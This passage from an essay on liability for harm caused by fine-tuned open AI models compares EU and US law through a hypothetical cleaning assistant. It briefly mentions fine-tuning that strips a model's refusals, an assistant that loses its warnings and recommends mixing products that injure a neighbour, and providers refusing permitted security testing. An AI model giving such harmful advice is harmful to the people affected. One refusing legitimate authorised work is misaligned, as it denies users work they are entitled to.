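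Almost none of a host's customers would reach that threshold. For a model with 40 billion active parameters, it is 125 trillion tokens of fine-tuning, so the developer would have remained responsible after a customer removed the model's refusals with a few hundred examples. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that developers can't predict every use of their models and that the bill would harm open-source work. Supporters answered that the bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to predict perfectly.

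Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their use was. The bill would almost certainly not have covered GLM-5.3, for example, because a model with 39 billion active parameters would need more than 400 trillion tokens of training to qualify.

### One injury, several possible defendants

Suppose a Chinese developer releases an open model in January 2027. A Dutch shop that sells cleaning products uses a European host's service to fine-tune the model on friendly answers to ordinary customer questions. The host serves the fine-tuned model, and the shop puts it on its website as a cleaning assistant. When a user asks for a stronger drain cleaner, the assistant recommends mixing two products, which the original model would have warned against. The fumes injure the user's neighbour.

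Assuming the Netherlands has put the directive into law, the neighbour's best claim is against the shop, which sells the assistant under its own name. The neighbour doesn't have to prove that the shop was careless. The developer can defend itself by showing that the original model gave the warning, so the defect arose later. The host's position is less certain, because the shop chose the data but the host ran the training and supplied the finished model.

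If the same thing happened in the United States, the neighbour would probably accuse the shop of negligence for not testing the assistant, and might make the same claim against the host. No court has decided a case like this, so the answers below are predictions.

| Who changed the model? | Likely answer in the EU | Likely answer in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, by accident | Shop liable, host uncertain, developer has a good defence | Shop and perhaps host, for failing to test |
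| Shop, by deliberately removing warnings | Shop liable, with a weaker case against the others | Strong case against the shop, possibly with punitive damages |
| Host, by compressing the model to save money | Shop still liable, host probably liable too | Host becomes a main target |
| Nobody: the original gives the same answer | Shop and probably developer liable | Stronger case against the developer, and the shop may still be at fault for not testing |
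| A volunteer, who published the derivative for free | Shop liable, volunteer exempt | Shop, as the volunteer may be impossible to find or unable to pay |

The negligence claims depend most on what the host knew. If the host compared the two models, saw the warnings disappear and released the new one without telling the shop, the neighbour has a strong case against it. If the host never tested, the neighbour must argue that a reasonable host would have. If the host tested properly, found nothing and warned the shop about the remaining risk, it has a good defence to negligence. These precautions would not protect a host that counted as a manufacturer under the EU directive, since that liability doesn't depend on carelessness.

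Logs can help either side by showing what the assistant recommended and which change removed the warning, provided they record the request, the answer and the exact model file. With zero data retention, the neighbour might have to rely on the user's screenshot, and the host might be unable to show that the shop altered the answer before displaying it. An EU court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence it has, so a lack of voluntary logs doesn't by itself create a presumption against the host. Deleting logs after learning of the injury is much riskier, because American courts can punish a party for destroying evidence.

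If the user meant to poison the neighbour, an American host could argue that the crime broke the causal link between its mistake and the injury. In the EU, the user's crime wouldn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, but the neighbour would still have to show that the assistant was defective, and people may not be entitled to expect a cleaning assistant to withstand every determined criminal.

### Who should bear the cost?

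Many arguments for developer liability start from ordinary product liability law. Stanciuc reports that Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay. Developers know the most about their models, can test them against malicious fine-tuning before release, and can't recall the weights afterwards. Frontier developers also tend to have more money than the people who modify their models.

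The comparison to a charger is less convincing when someone else has rewired it. In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), Dries Buytaert, founder of the website software Drupal, argues that responsibility should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. Drupal's developers aren't responsible for a fraudulent website just because its owner used their code, but they must handle security flaws in the code responsibly. For AI, Buytaert would hold developers responsible for testing and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse.

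Any new liability rules also face a political objection. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member of the European Parliament, argues that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act's fines don't compensate victims, and the directive doesn't cover businesses or purely financial losses. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says several members of parliament worry that people and European businesses lack full protection when AI companies' experiments cause harm.

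Putting liability on the modifier fits the principle of control well, because the modifier chose the data, knows the intended use and can test the result. Gomes points to the Product Liability Directive as the law that makes businesses liable for the modified models they deploy. But many modifiers are small or anonymous, and a judgment doesn't help a victim if the modifier can't be found or is a company with no money or insurance. Gomes accepts that while liability gives commercial companies a reason to be careful, it does little about non-commercial misuse.

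A host is easier to find and more likely to be able to pay. It can also spread the cost of one automated test over thousands of customers. Buytaert mentions bars, which in many American states can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The analogy supports holding a host liable when it ignores clear signs of danger, but not for everything its customers do. It works poorly for a company that only rents out machines and can't see the requests sent to the model.

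Broad liability could also make hosts refuse legitimate work. If every hacking-related request exposed them to a lawsuit, hosts that run managed endpoints would probably refuse even security testers with written permission. Mishcon de Reya notes that closed-model companies often do this.

When some defendants can't pay, joint liability protects the victim best. Suppose an injury costs €1 million, and a court assigns 60% of the fault to the customer, 30% to the developer and 10% to the host. The customer is bankrupt and the developer is beyond the court's reach. Under joint liability, the host pays the full €1 million. If each company pays only its own share, the host pays €100,000 and the victim loses the other €900,000. Compulsory insurance for companies that modify models commercially could reduce both the host's burden and the victim's loss, though insurers have little experience from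 which to set a price.

Joint liability also gives companies less reason to rearrange their roles on paper. Yew and colleagues describe ways to follow the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose, such as adding a person who formally approves an AI's advice. A company might likewise move its fine-tuning into a subsidiary with no assets, but this would achieve less if the victim could also sue the company selling the finished product.

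The effect on open release depends mostly on whether developers are liable for harm caused by changes they didn't make. A developer can't count the derivatives of its model, so it couldn't estimate the cost of that liability, and it earns nothing from most downloads to offset it. It might keep its next model closed, and small developers would probably be the first to stop releasing weights. Liability for defects in the original model, or for hiding known weaknesses, would be easier to predict. For accidental damage from fine-tuning, there is a good case for making the modifier primarily liable, with the host sharing liability if it skipped a cheap test or ignored a bad result.
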